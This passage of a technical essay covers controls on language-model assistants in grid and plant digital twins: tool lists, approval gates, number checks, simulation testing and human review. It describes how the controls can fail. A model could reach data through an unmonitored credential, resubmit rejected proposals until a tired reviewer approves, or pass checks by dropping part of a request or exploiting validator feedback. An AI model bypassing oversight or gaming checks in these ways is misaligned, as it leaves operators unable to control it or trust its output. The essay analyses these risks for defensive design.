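| List of permitted tools | All 9 attempts to use a forbidden tool got past the layer |
| Approval gate | All 45 actions ran without approval |
| Step limit | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps; one made 14 calls |

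The nine forbidden calls failed even with the list off, because the model had invented the tools it called. To test whether the list could block a real tool, the researchers added a harmless hidden one. It ran when the list was off, and the layer blocked it when the list was on. The other 18 malformed requests also failed without the argument checks, but a plant should not rely on a tool to reject bad input that the layer has let through.

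The layer also sends the model a short summary (such as the highest value and the number of overloads) instead of the raw data, and it checks the numbers in the model's draft before the operator sees it.

| Summary | Check on the draft | Answers shown with unsupported numbers | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 of 132 | 90.2% |
| Off | On | 0 of 132 | 85.6% |
| On | Off | 1 of 132 | 90.9% |
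| Off | Off | 9 of 132 | 80.3% |

The check on the draft enforces the rule, and the summary helps the model comply. The check is strict, so it is only practical if the model rarely triggers it. Without summaries, the layer withheld 60 of 132 drafts, although only 9 contained unsupported numbers. The other 51 broke the rule about labels in some other way, for example by typing a correct number.

The controls added 12 milliseconds to a request that took about 2.1 seconds in total, and 16 milliseconds with eight people using the system at once, which is too little for anyone to notice. However, the timed requests only read data, so these figures leave out the wait for human approval, which is the main delay an approval gate adds.

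### What 590 runs without a violation prove

A rule that held 590 times could still fail on the next request. Mylonas and colleagues therefore calculated how low the true compliance rate could plausibly be. Suppose that each run keeps the rules with probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs keep them is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p that gives a perfect record a 5% chance:

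pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 590 runs, p = 0.05^(1/590) = 0.9949, or 99.49%

If the true rate were lower than 99.49%, a perfect record over 590 runs would happen less than 5% of the time. That figure is a one-sided 95% bound, with only a lower side because the observed rate is 100%. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for that case. The highest plausible violation rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, which is 0.51% here.

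That is about one violation in 197 requests. A control room with 200 requests a day could have about one violation a day, and that rate would still be consistent with the test results. For all 1,416 runs of the four models, the bound is 99.79%, or about one violation in 473 requests. Only 75 of the main model's 590 runs tested the approval rule, so its bound is lower, at 96.08%.

Even these figures are too favourable for live use, because the runs were not independent. Each task appeared five times, and with randomness set to zero the model will often do the same thing each time. The 118 tasks also had only 87 different texts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that this is a common problem, and that counting every question as independent overstates how much evidence a benchmark provides. The bound drops quickly if repeats count only once:

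| What counts as one independent test | Number | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 590 | 99.49% |
| Each task | 118 | 97.5% |
| Each different text | 87 | 96.6% |
| Each task that tests the approval rule | 15 | 81.9% |

The lower rows are too pessimistic, since a repeat provides some new information, but they better reflect how many different situations the researchers tried.

More repeats would not help much. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

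Variance of the average = (B + W ÷ N) ÷ M

Here, B is how much the success rate varies between tasks, W is how much results vary when the model repeats a task, N is the number of repeats and M is the number of tasks. Running each task a thousand times would make W ÷ N tiny but leave B ÷ M unchanged, because only adding new tasks reduces it. Repeats also can't correct for tasks that don't resemble the real work.

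Live requests also come in a different mix from those in the benchmark, and the difficult ones may come together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how failures cluster when similar inputs arrive in a row or when one failure leaves the software in a bad state. In a control room, a storm could bring missing readings, failed services and hurried requests within the same hour. The benchmark mostly tested these problems one at a time.

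Safety-critical systems need far more evidence. The target for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tests for 99% confidence that the system meets this target. (The formula above gives about 46,000 if every test succeeds.) An assistant might need to meet that standard if it could disconnect a city, but not if it only reads data.

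For rules enforced by fixed software, reviewing the code is probably better evidence than another thousand runs, because a reviewer can check whether any path bypasses the gate. *Agenra* proves mathematically that every protected call matches an unused permit. Mylonas and colleagues have not yet attempted a formal proof for their layer.

A proof would still depend on the labels designers give to tools. For example, the Greek system labels its single-hour simulation read-only because the layer runs it without saving the result. When an operator runs the same simulation from the dashboard, it can create notifications. If a later update made the assistant save results too and nobody changed the label, the simulation would have a side effect without needing approval, and the log would show no violation.

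### Correct numbers that answer the wrong question

In 11 of the main model's 310 runs on ordinary requests (3.5%), it chose the wrong data or the wrong details.

| Error | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 5 | A solar forecast when the operator asked for wind |
| Hour | 3 | The hour next to the one in the request |
| Date | 2 | A period that started on a neighbouring day |
| Count | 1 | The default number of notifications instead of three |

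Every number in these answers was grounded, but a grounded number can still fail to answer the question. If an operator asks about overloads at 19:00 and gets the result for 18:00, the number is genuine, has the right unit and comes with a complete record of its source, but it is for the wrong hour.

Mylonas and colleagues point out that none of these errors could trigger an action, because the approval gate was still in place. But the gate checks only the model's own actions. The operator presumably had a reason for asking, and control-room staff can operate the grid without the assistant. A wrong answer could therefore persuade someone to leave a line in service, and the gate would not catch it.

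Anyone who reads the answer closely can see the error, because the source line names the tool and its arguments. "Solar" is fairly easy to notice when the request was about wind, but "18:00" is easier to miss. The researchers plan to study whether operators catch such errors, but there is no evidence yet either way.

Software could catch some of these errors earlier. The researchers propose a list of sources that are easy to confuse, so that the layer would ask the operator which one they meant before fetching anything. The layer could also compare any date or hour in the request with the arguments, which might have caught five of the eleven errors. If the number of notifications had been a required field with no default, the model could not have left it out.

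Labels that mark numbers as verified have a similar weakness. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes that software compare each number with its source and mark it if they match. The program that displays the answer adds the mark, so a model can't fake one by typing "verified". Solatorio warns that users may take the mark to mean that the whole answer is right.

The rules for what counts as a match also need care. Solatorio's method can accept rounded numbers, which is fine for economic growth figures. But on the Greek grid, the lowest permitted voltage is 0.95 of the normal value, so rounding 0.946 to two decimals would hide a violation.

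A grounded number can still describe the grid inaccurately. The Greek twin divides the total load for each hour equally among its 20 loads, so a city could get the same share as a small town. It treats the power stations of each type similarly. This may be good enough to test the software, but operators would need a twin with the real distribution of load to decide whether a particular line is safe.

 

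The model also writes the words around the numbers. The layer would block an invented load of 97%, but it has no rule to stop the model from calling a real load of 118% "acceptable".

### Two lines become one

In three of the 60 ordinary runs that needed approval, the operator named two power lines in the request, but the model included only one in its proposal. The gate worked as designed each time, holding the proposal and tying the token to exactly what the model had proposed. An approval would therefore have authorised the wrong simulation, but no other action.

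This could be a serious mistake. Operators generally run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line, so a simulation with only one line out would probably look reassuring, even though losing both lines might overload a third. Someone who approved the proposal without noticing that it omitted a line would have a log entry, a valid approval and grounded numbers to support the wrong conclusion.

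A program played the operator and approved proposals automatically, so the test can't show how often people would notice. The perfect score for approvals means only that the software waited for permission and then ran what the permission covered.

### What the reviewer still has to judge

| Control | What the software guarantees | What it leaves to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | No other tool runs | Whether the model chose the right one |
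| Step limit | The model stops calling tools | Whether it stopped too early |
| Approval gate | An approved action runs at most once, with the approved arguments | Whether the action matches the request and is a good idea |
| Grounded numbers | Each number comes from the twin's results or the checked request | Whether it answers the question, whether the twin is accurate, and whether the explanation fits |

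The step limit is a compromise. With a limit of three, the main model completed 19 of the 24 runs that needed several steps, compared with 21 with a limit of five or eight. Designers should therefore set the limit slightly above the number of steps the longest normal task needs.

All these guarantees also depend on the model having no other route to the twin. If a developer later gives the model a database password to speed up a weekly report, the model can read and perhaps change data without going through the layer, and the log will have no record of that access.

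## Testing a proposed action in the twin

An approval gate can stop an unauthorised action, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the action is a good idea. Simulating it in the twin first can help by showing what would probably happen.

Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, proposed testing a language model's suggestions in a twin for the control rooms of US power grids. The twin simulates each suggested action, and the operator sees only those that look safe. Before deciding, the operator can also have the twin simulate complications, such as a loss of communications. This was an early concept, and the paper doesn't show whether the simulations would catch bad advice. Its only reported result was for a different task, in which a language model matched equipment names between two models of a grid in minutes instead of weeks.

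### From a proposal to evidence

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested a more detailed version of this idea. They simulated a chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and had language models respond to faults such as a failed pump. The models could change settings or start spare pumps, but they couldn't override the plant's interlocks, which are fixed safety rules that cut the heating or stop the plant when a pressure or level passes its limit.

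With some additions for a real plant, the procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the plant's current state into the twin, including active faults, controller settings and limits. Leave out anything that nobody could know yet, such as when a fault will clear.
2. Simulate the proposal and a no-change case from that same state. OperAItor simulates 30 minutes of plant time for each.
3. Discard every proposal that breaks a hard constraint.
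4. Rank the proposals that remain.
5. Repeat the simulations with other plausible values for the uncertain inputs, and discard any proposal that now breaks a constraint.
6. Show the reviewer both cases, how close each came to a limit, and which assumptions could change the result.

*From Detection to Action* adds that the simulation needs the timing of each step and the speed of each change. Opening a valve over ten minutes can have a very different effect from opening it all at once.

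The software has to reject proposals that violate a constraint before it ranks the rest. If it combined output and temperature into one score, a proposal with very high output could rank first despite being too hot.

The no-change case matters because a proposal with a bad predicted outcome can still be the best option. Suppose the twin predicts that the plant will stop 22 minutes after a cut in feed, but in nine minutes without one. The cut gives the operator 13 more minutes to find the cause. OperAItor's twin check would allow the cut because it delays the stop. Another check in the same study rejects any plan predicted to cross a protective limit, even if doing nothing is worse. I would be wary of applying either rule automatically in a real plant, so it seems best to keep such a proposal out of the normal ranking and show it to the operator as an emergency measure.

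The second check also compares safety margins. It gives a variable a margin of 1 at its normal value and 0 at its limit, and rejects a plan if the smallest margin falls more than 0.2 below that of the no-change case. For example, the normal pressure in the distillation column is 1.0 bar and the limit is 1.35 bar. If the pressure peaks at 1.28 bar with the proposal and 1.14 bar without it, the margins are:

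- With the proposal: (1.35 − 1.28) ÷ (1.35 − 1.0) = 0.2
- With no change: (1.35 − 1.14) ÷ (1.35 − 1.0) = 0.6

The check would reject this proposal even though it stays below the limit.

Testing every combination of a high and a low value for three inputs takes eight simulations. Ko and Lin needed 164 seconds per simulation. At that speed, eight runs in sequence would take about 22 minutes, so the plant needs either a faster twin or several copies running at once.

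### When a simulation fails or stops early

A simulated test needs three possible results: pass, fail and no result. A simulation that crashes after 20 of its 30 minutes can't count as a pass, just as a failed calculation on the Greek grid can't count as zero overloads.

When Vyas and Mercangöz scored their tests, they counted a run that the software could not finish as a plant stop, but recorded it separately from a real one. This is a sensible default because equations often become hard to solve in extreme conditions, such as when a tank runs dry, so an unfinished run may indicate danger. The separate record matters because the fault may also lie in the software, in which case someone needs to repair the twin.

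A simulation should run long enough for the slowest serious effect to appear. A 30-minute test would miss a tank overflow that happens after 40 minutes. If OperAItor finds only a partial remedy in its twin check, it schedules another decision ten minutes later.

The real plant also keeps changing while the simulation runs. Vyas and Mercangöz stopped their simulated plant's clock during each decision, which nobody can do with a real reactor. If the plant no longer matches the simulation's starting state at the last check before the action, the software should repeat the simulation. *From Detection to Action* sets a time limit for finding a safe plan, after which the safety system takes over.

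### How simulation compares with other checks

OperAItor compares five ways of handling a proposed action. One only checks that the plant's software can carry it out. Each of the other four adds something to that check: a second call to the same language model to judge the proposal, a simulation in the twin, fixed rules about evidence and authority, or those rules plus a simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz tested four language models on 20 fault scenarios.

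| Set-up | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No language model | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with an added check | 5–8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no added check | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, judged by a second call to itself | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with fixed rules | 7 |

At the study's assumed prices, the faults cost $399,000 without a language model. With an added check, the three stronger models recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of that.

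The weakest model did worse when it judged its own proposals, which suggests that a second opinion from the same model helps little. For the other three models, the results of all the added checks were within three stops of each other, so simulation had no large advantage over fixed rules. This is surprising because the twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant. One explanation is that a twin can only reject bad proposals, and the language model still has to propose a good one. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could have saved the plant.

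### Sending failed plans back to the language model

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier framework in which a language model proposes a plan, a simulation tries it, and a validator checks the result. If the plan fails, another call to the language model turns the reasons for the failure into new instructions for the next attempt.

In the first experiment, the model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation on a map of permitted moves. The maps had 4 to 25 states and up to 300 moves, and the model could retry five times. The totals below come from adding up the results for ten map sizes with 20 maps each. (The paper's abstract gives 180 maps, not 200.)

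| Model | Valid at first | Valid after retries | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 186 | 200 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 168 | 200 | 32 of 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 106 | 122 | 16 of 94 |

Retries therefore helped most where the model already did well. On two of the smaller map sizes, Llama failed on 11 maps and solved none of them, despite using all five retries on each. Vyas and Mercangöz found that most retries repeated an earlier route, although the model had been instructed to avoid this. Software could easily block such repeats by keeping a list of failed plans.

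The simulation modelled no physics and only checked whether each move was on the map. An ordinary route-finding algorithm would have found the shortest route on every map that had a valid one. The validator accepted any valid route, and on the largest maps GPT-4o mini's routes averaged 3.6 steps, while the shortest routes averaged 2.5.

The second experiment used two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The language model set their power to keep the average temperature on target. Vyas and Mercangöz compared it with a PID controller, the standard kind in industry, which adjusts the power according to the size, duration and trend of the error. On the real heaters, the average error was 0.76 degrees with the controller and 1.03 with GPT-3.5. In the twin, it was 0.21 with the controller, 0.62 with GPT-3.5 and 0.82 with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's error in the twin was about three times the controller's,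 although the paper describes their performance as similar.

On the real equipment, a decision took 34 seconds on average. The heaters kept running in the meantime, so the model was correcting its plan based on temperatures that had already changed. This led to more retries and longer delays. In the twin, which paused while the model worked, a decision took 12 seconds.

The language model was also a poor substitute for a simulation. When it predicted a heater's temperature itself, the prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

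The heater system had a more serious flaw for anyone who wants to copy it. When it ran out of retries, it applied the best action it had found, even if that action had not passed the test. The framework's general design instead hands control to a cautious fallback or a person, and a plant should do the same.

### Does correction repair the plan?

Retrying after a failed test sometimes fixes the plan. If the validator reports that a route uses a forbidden move and the model replaces that move, the new route is valid. But a plan can also pass because the test missed its fault, and every retry gives the model another chance to produce such a plan.

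Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of bad plans. If the model submits six different bad plans and the test's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Feedback could raise that figure, because it reveals what the test measures.

A simple score can also be high for a bad result. In *LLM experiments with simulation* (Xia, Dittler and colleagues, 2024), a language model tried to mix light, normal and heavy balls evenly in a simulated container. The score depended on how varied each ball's neighbours were. A container could score well with every heavy ball in the bottom half, if heavy and normal balls alternated there and light and normal balls alternated in the top half. The paper shows only four runs, which is too few to estimate how often the model finds such solutions.

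One remedy is a final test that the model has received no feedback on, with a different starting state or a longer simulation. Software should also check that the corrected plan still does everything the operator asked for, since the model can easily pass by dropping a difficult part of the request. The reviewer should see the number of attempts, because a plan that passed on the sixth try deserves a closer look than one that passed on the first.

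### MAKA's checks on machining advice

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that recommends small changes to a cutting tool's path and settings so that titanium rotor blades come out closer to their design. MAKA uses simulations of the cutting process and scans of 16 finished blades.

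Before an engineer sees a recommendation, a component called the critic checks four things:

- The answer fits the request.
- Every number comes from a calculation tool.
- Retrieved documents support any machining rule that the answer relies on.
- The correction is physically plausible, within its maximum size and in the right direction. (A correction in the wrong direction would double the error.)

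The critic can accept the recommendation, return it for revision or escalate it to a person. If the attempts run out, it escalates the recommendation and lists the checks that failed. This is safer than applying the best failed attempt.

Hoang and colleagues tested the critic on 75 questions with six language models. They ran each question on each model with and without the critic, giving 450 pairs of runs. In 423 of the pairs, they removed some of the hints about which calculation tools the question required. They scored the choice of tools from 0 to 1, counting both missing and unnecessary tools. The average score rose from 0.29 without the critic to 0.67 with it, and the critic restored every missing tool in 61% of the affected trials.

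This shows that the critic often notices a missing calculation. The test did not measure whether the critic would stop a correction that was too large or in the wrong direction, which matters more to the person approving the correction.

One of the paper's examples also includes a reply whose explanation does not match its numbers, though the numbers may be right. The user asks for corrections for parts 4 to 16, meaning blades. The explanation refers to inspection pairs 4 to 16, which are places on a blade, but the table starts at pair 2.

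In the twin, MAKA's corrections reduced the predicted error from around 0.25 mm to about 0.025 mm over most of the blade. Hoang and colleagues present this as a check before use and do not claim to have corrected a real blade. The largest errors appeared in the same places in their simulations and scans, but they did not aim to match the sizes of those errors point by point. The predicted improvement is therefore a reason to cut a test blade, but not enough evidence to change a production run.

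### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Before relying on a prediction, the reviewer needs to know how good the twin is at making it. Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues explain three kinds of evidence for judging this in *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins*. Their examples are medical, but the ideas apply equally well to a plant.

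Verification tests whether the software solves its equations correctly, for example by halving the time step and checking whether the answer changes. This test would expose the error in the heater experiment, where a language model tried to cover 30 seconds in a single step.

Validation tests whether a twin's predictions match reality for the intended use. A twin that predicts temperatures well between 60 °C and 80 °C may be wrong at 90 °C, where a liquid might start to boil. Plants have the least data near their limits because operators try to avoid them.

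Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction could be from the truth. Some uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as how much dirt has built up in a cooler, and an inspection can reduce this uncertainty. The rest comes from natural variation, such as changes in the weather, and remains even with a perfect model.

A twin keeps changing, so it needs to be validated more than once. Sel and colleagues ask how often to repeat the validation but give no fixed interval. Operators can record each prediction next to the outcome, and validate again when the errors grow or someone changes the equipment. Because the plant only carries out proposals that passed, operators will learn when the twin wrongly approved a proposal, but rarely when it wrongly rejected one.

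### A prediction of 86 °C with a limit of 90 °C

Suppose a reactor must stay below 90 °C and the twin predicts that a proposal will take it to 86 °C. The proposal passes a simple comparison with the limit, but the twin's past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, so the real temperature could exceed 90 °C.

(90 − 86) ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 standard deviations

The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds 1.6 standard deviations in one direction is about 5%. If the twin also reads 1.5 °C low, the expected temperature is really 87.5 °C:

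(90 − 87.5) ÷ 2.5 = 1 standard deviation

The chance of exceeding the limit is now about 16%, or roughly one in six. A small constant error has tripled the risk.

| Predicted temperature | Chance of exceeding 90 °C | Chance if the twin reads 1.5 °C low |
|---|---|---|
| 86 °C | 5% | 16% |
| 84 °C | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 82 °C | 0.07% | 0.5% |

If the plant accepts a 1% risk, the automatic check should reject any prediction above about 84 °C, even if the twin's predictions have no constant error. The acceptable risk depends on what happens at 90 °C. A 5% risk might be acceptable if the result is a spoiled batch, but not if it is a burst vessel.

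Comparing the 5% with the no-change case shows whether the proposal raises or lowers the risk. If the reactor would stay at 80 °C without the proposal, the chance of exceeding the limit is only about 0.003%. If it would reach 93 °C, that chance is 88%, and the proposal makes the plant much safer.

These figures assume that the standard deviation is known accurately. If it came from only ten past comparisons, the 5% would be closer to 8%. Large errors may also be more common than a normal distribution implies, especially during faults.

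### When the proposal and the simulation share an error

A constant error is easy to correct once someone knows about it, but it may not show up in the plant's records. If a thermometer reads 1.5 °C low, the twin starts from a temperature that is too low. The same thermometer then measures the result, so the prediction and the measurement agree, and the past errors average zero.

One of OperAItor's faults makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, so a controller that holds the reading there would let the real pressure rise to 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the first interlock acts. A language model that used this sensor would receive a normal reading, and a twin that took its starting state from the sensor would start with the same error. Vyas and Mercangöz's twin avoided the problem because it copied the simulated plant's true state,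 which no twin of a real plant can do.

A misunderstood request has the same effect. Ko and Lin separate the language model's interpretation, the simulation and the operator's decision so that none of them alone determines what is done. But when the scissors request was mistranslated, the simulation tested the wrong priority rule and showed that the robots had followed it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong, and the twin passes every good proposal and catches 90% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 proposals, it passes 900 good and 10 wrong, so about 1% of those that pass are wrong. Now suppose half of the wrong proposals come from data or a misreading that the twin shares, and it catches none of those but still catches 90% of the other wrong ones. It then passes 55 wrong proposals, and almost 6% of those that pass are wrong.

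The right extra check depends on the error.

| Shared error | Separate measurement | Second model with the same inputs | Comparison with the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor reads low | Can find it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| The twin has a wrong equation | Can find it after the action | Can find it before the action | Misses it |
| The language model misread the request | Misses it | Misses it | Can find it |

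A second model helps most if different people built it with different assumptions. If both models leave out the same leak, their predictions will agree despite the error. When the predictions differ, it is safer to use the one closer to the limit until someone finds the cause.

A separate measurement is especially valuable in an interlock, because the interlock can then stop the plant even if the language model, the twin and the reviewer have all relied on the same bad sensor. OperAItor's interlocks work this way, but they still depend on working equipment. In another of OperAItor's faults, the valve that releases hydrogen can open to only 20%, so the pressure may keep rising even after an interlock signals the valve to open fully.

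## Deciding what a person must approve and what they are shown

An interlock acts within seconds, but most of a language model's proposals concern slower decisions that a person can review first. If a person has to approve every proposal, they will have too little time for the few that could hurt someone. Plant staff therefore have to decide which proposals need approval.

Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, use "human in the loop" to mean the explicit and continuous involvement of people in how a manufacturing system perceives, decides and controls. This definition covers both someone who watches a dashboard and someone who can block a command, so it doesn't specify what a person must approve and what they are only shown. Their review sorts the literature into four modules: human oversight, the plant with its twin,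 the language model, and verification. They present this as a way to organise research, not as a validated framework, so a plant can't adopt it as a procedure.

Prototypes define the person's role more precisely, but each covers only one kind of decision. In FacProcessTwin, the operator picks the right tag for a step. In Ko and Lin's prototype, the operator accepts, revises or cancels one strategy. In the Greek grid prototype, one user has five minutes to approve one call with exact arguments. A plant with many kinds of decision needs a way to sort them.

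### Sorting decisions by what could go wrong

Severity is the worst result that could plausibly follow from a wrong proposal. It may be a nuisance (a report that someone has to run again), a loss (a spoiled batch) or an injury. Engineers should set the severity of each type of action in advance, because a language model that rates its own proposals may rate a dangerous one as routine.

Reversibility depends on timing. Restoring the old setting only helps if someone notices the mistake soon enough:

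time to notice + time to undo < time until harm

Suppose a wrong valve setting would make a tank overflow in 20 minutes. Operators can reverse the change in time if an alarm sounds after five minutes and closing the valve takes two, but not if they only find out on an hourly round.

The time available is how long the decision can wait. If a review would take longer than that, a person can't be the safeguard. Uncertainty covers the request, the data and the twin. It is high if a reading is missing, a prediction is close to a limit, or the model has never made this kind of proposal before.

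These properties lead to five questions:

1. Does the proposal change anything? If not, let it run and review a sample later.
2. Can the decision wait for a review? If not, leave it to an interlock or a fixed procedure that engineers approved in advance.
3. Could it injure someone or weaken a safeguard? If so, a person should approve each case.
4. Could someone notice a mistake and undo it in time? If not, a person should again approve each case. If so, approval by class or a veto period may be enough.
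5. Is anything unusually uncertain? If so, use a stricter arrangement than the earlier answers suggest.

### Four ways to involve a reviewer

| Arrangement | How it works | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Nothing happens until a person accepts the proposal | Rare decisions that are dangerous or hard to undo | Every proposal has to wait |
| Approval by class | A person approves a type of action within set limits, and software lets matching proposals through | Frequent, similar changes with small effects | Small changes can add up |
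| Veto period | The action goes ahead after a set time unless someone objects | Reversible changes where delay is costly and someone is on duty | Silence may mean that nobody looked |
| Later review of a sample | The action runs at once, and a person checks some cases afterwards | Queries and other actions that change nothing | It can't prevent harm |

A class needs a limit on the total change as well as on each step. If software may change a line's hourly target by up to three instruments at a time without review, ten changes in the same direction could raise or lower it by 30. Software should also assign the class from the exact arguments, since the model could describe a large change as minor.

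A veto period reverses the usual default, so an unanswered proposal goes ahead instead of expiring as it does on the Greek grid. The notice therefore offers no protection if it appears while the control room is empty. It is safer to start the veto period only after someone has opened the notice, and to cancel the action if nobody does.

Sampling has to be random to give a fair estimate of the error rate, and small samples often miss errors. If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Reviewers should also look at every answer that an automatic check flagged, but the plant should count those separately, or the error rate will look too high.

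### Three requests, three kinds of review

| | Data query | Schedule change | Change to a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "How many instruments did line 3 sort yesterday?" | "Sort set 7 before sets 5 and 6" | "Raise the reactor's limit from 90 °C to 93 °C" |
| Worst plausible result | A wrong figure in a report | A late operation | A burst vessel |
| Can someone undo it in time? | There is nothing to undo | Usually, if they notice before the set is due | Perhaps not |
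| Time available | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Days |
| Review | A sample, later | By class, or individually if a set is due soon | Individual approval by two people |

A query needs more attention once its answer supports a decision. If an operator relies on a load figure to keep a power line in service, that figure and its source should appear on the approval screen for the decision.

The schedule change shows that an action's type isn't always enough to decide whether a person must approve it. Swapping two sets that nobody needs until tomorrow could belong to an approved class, but the same swap three hours before an operation could harm a patient, so a person should approve it. Software can distinguish the two cases by the sets' due times, and should treat a set without a due time as urgent.

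While a wrong safety limit is in force, the twin tests every other proposal against it, and some that should fail will pass. The model should therefore have no tool that changes the limit, even though the limit is a number in a settings file and looks easy to restore. The model can draft a request for the change, which engineers then handle like any other safety change. Even Xia, whose group let a language model run laboratory equipment, lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation of the design.

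### What the reviewer needs to see

A screen for the schedule change might look like this, with invented figures:

```
You asked (10:10):   "Get set 7 off line 2 by 12:30"
Line 2 will:         sort set 7 before sets 5 and 6
Exact change:        order on line 2, from 5, 6, 7 to 7, 5, 6
Line 2 now:          running, no active faults (10:12)

                     Proposal    No change   Set 7 on line 4
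Set 7 finished       11:40       14:25       12:10
Set 5 finished       13:05       11:40       11:40
Set 6 finished       14:25       13:00       13:00
Lowest throughput    83 ± 2      84 ± 2      82 ± 2
Limit (at least 80)  pass        pass        pass

Missing:             due time for set 5
Decide by:           11:05 (set 7 takes 85 minutes)

[Accept]   [Change]   [Reject]   [Pass to shift manager]
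```

The proposal meets the deadline and passes the throughput limit, so it would look fine on a screen that showed only those two facts. The other columns show that it delays set 5 by 85 minutes, and nobody has entered a due time for set 5. If the hospital needs that set at noon, the proposal will make another operation late. Moving set 7 to line 4 avoids the problem, but someone has to carry the trays.

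The "no change" column shows that rejecting the proposal would make set 7 almost two hours late.

Fixed software should write everything on this screen, including the error margins. In *Participatory Digital Twins for Chronic Care*, a proposal for digital twins of patients, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) want uncertainty to be visible but warn that language models communicate it unreliably, particularly as numbers. The model's explanation can go underneath, but it shouldn't replace the evidence. In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners call it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for such equipment.

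CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For each serious proposal, the screen could show one of these checks, such as reading the label on the tray.

### Accepting, changing or rejecting a proposal

When a reviewer accepts a proposal, the software should run exactly what the screen shows. Changing a proposal creates a new one, because the simulation results apply only to the old version. For example, if the reviewer moves set 5 ahead of set 7, the software has to simulate the new order and show the results before anyone can accept it.

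Reviewers who reject a proposal should pick a reason from a short list, such as a misread request, bad data, a poor plan or bad timing, so that designers know what to fix. The software should also block the model from resubmitting the same proposal unless something relevant has changed. Otherwise, the model may keep submitting it until a tired reviewer approves it.

Who should approve a proposal depends on the likely error. The operator who made the request can spot a misreading because they know what they meant, but catching a false belief behind the request may take a second person who doesn't share it. A change to a safety limit needs both checks, so the requester confirms the interpretation and an engineer responsible for process safety approves the change. The engineer should decide without seeing the requester's opinion of the plan, since it is easy to agree with a colleague who has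 already approved it.

People without authority to approve a proposal may still know something important. Li and colleagues point out that patients know about stress and skipped meals that a medical twin's data may not show. A plant technician beside the machine may have heard a bearing grinding. The system should let such people attach a signed note to the proposal, even if only someone else, such as the shift manager, can approve it.

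The record should contain what the reviewer saw, including which data were missing, and the reviewer's name, choice and reason. It should also contain the time, the versions of the model and twin, and what happened afterwards. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or the model made a change. The plant should also keep rejected and expired proposals so it can measure how often the model was wrong and how often nobody answered.

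### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a prompt for approval, doing nothing is usually the right default for a simulation or a report. It can cause harm when the proposal affects the plant, which keeps running while the proposal waits. If a cooling pump has failed and the model proposes starting the spare, the reactor keeps heating up while the prompt goes unanswered. In the schedule example, set 7 will be late if nobody answers.

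Engineers should therefore choose a default for each type of decision in advance.

| Situation | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| A new simulation | The proposal expires |
| A schedule change | The old order stays, and the system calls the shift manager if a set would be late |
| A failed cooling pump | A fixed procedure starts the spare, with an interlock as backup |
| A request to relax a safety limit | The old limit stays |
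| A request to tighten a safety limit | The stricter limit applies until someone decides |

The last two rows differ because keeping the old value is only safe when the old value is stricter. If engineers repair a weld and someone proposes lowering a tank's maximum level from 3.0 m to 2.4 m, the tank shouldn't keep filling to 3.0 m just because nobody has answered the proposal. If the water is already at 2.6 m, the default could be to stop filling but not to drain the tank, because draining it might flood something else.

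The system also has to start the default action in time. Suppose a tank may overflow in 60 minutes, closing its inlet takes five, and the safety margin is 15. The system must start closing the inlet within 60 − 5 − 15 = 40 minutes. It could ask the operator at once, call the supervisor after ten minutes, and start closing the inlet after 40 if neither has answered. Closing an inlet can raise the pressure upstream, so engineers should test the default action in the twin before they rely on it.

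### One reviewer and 120 proposals

Suppose the model makes 120 proposals in an eight-hour shift and each takes six minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 720 minutes, but a reviewer working without breaks has only 480. They could review 80 proposals, leaving 40 unreviewed.

A new proposal arrives every four minutes but takes six to review, so each waits two minutes longer than the one before. The sixteenth waits half an hour, and the last of the shift waits almost four hours. In practice, the reviewer would probably keep up by spending only four minutes on each, and no log would record which checks they skipped.

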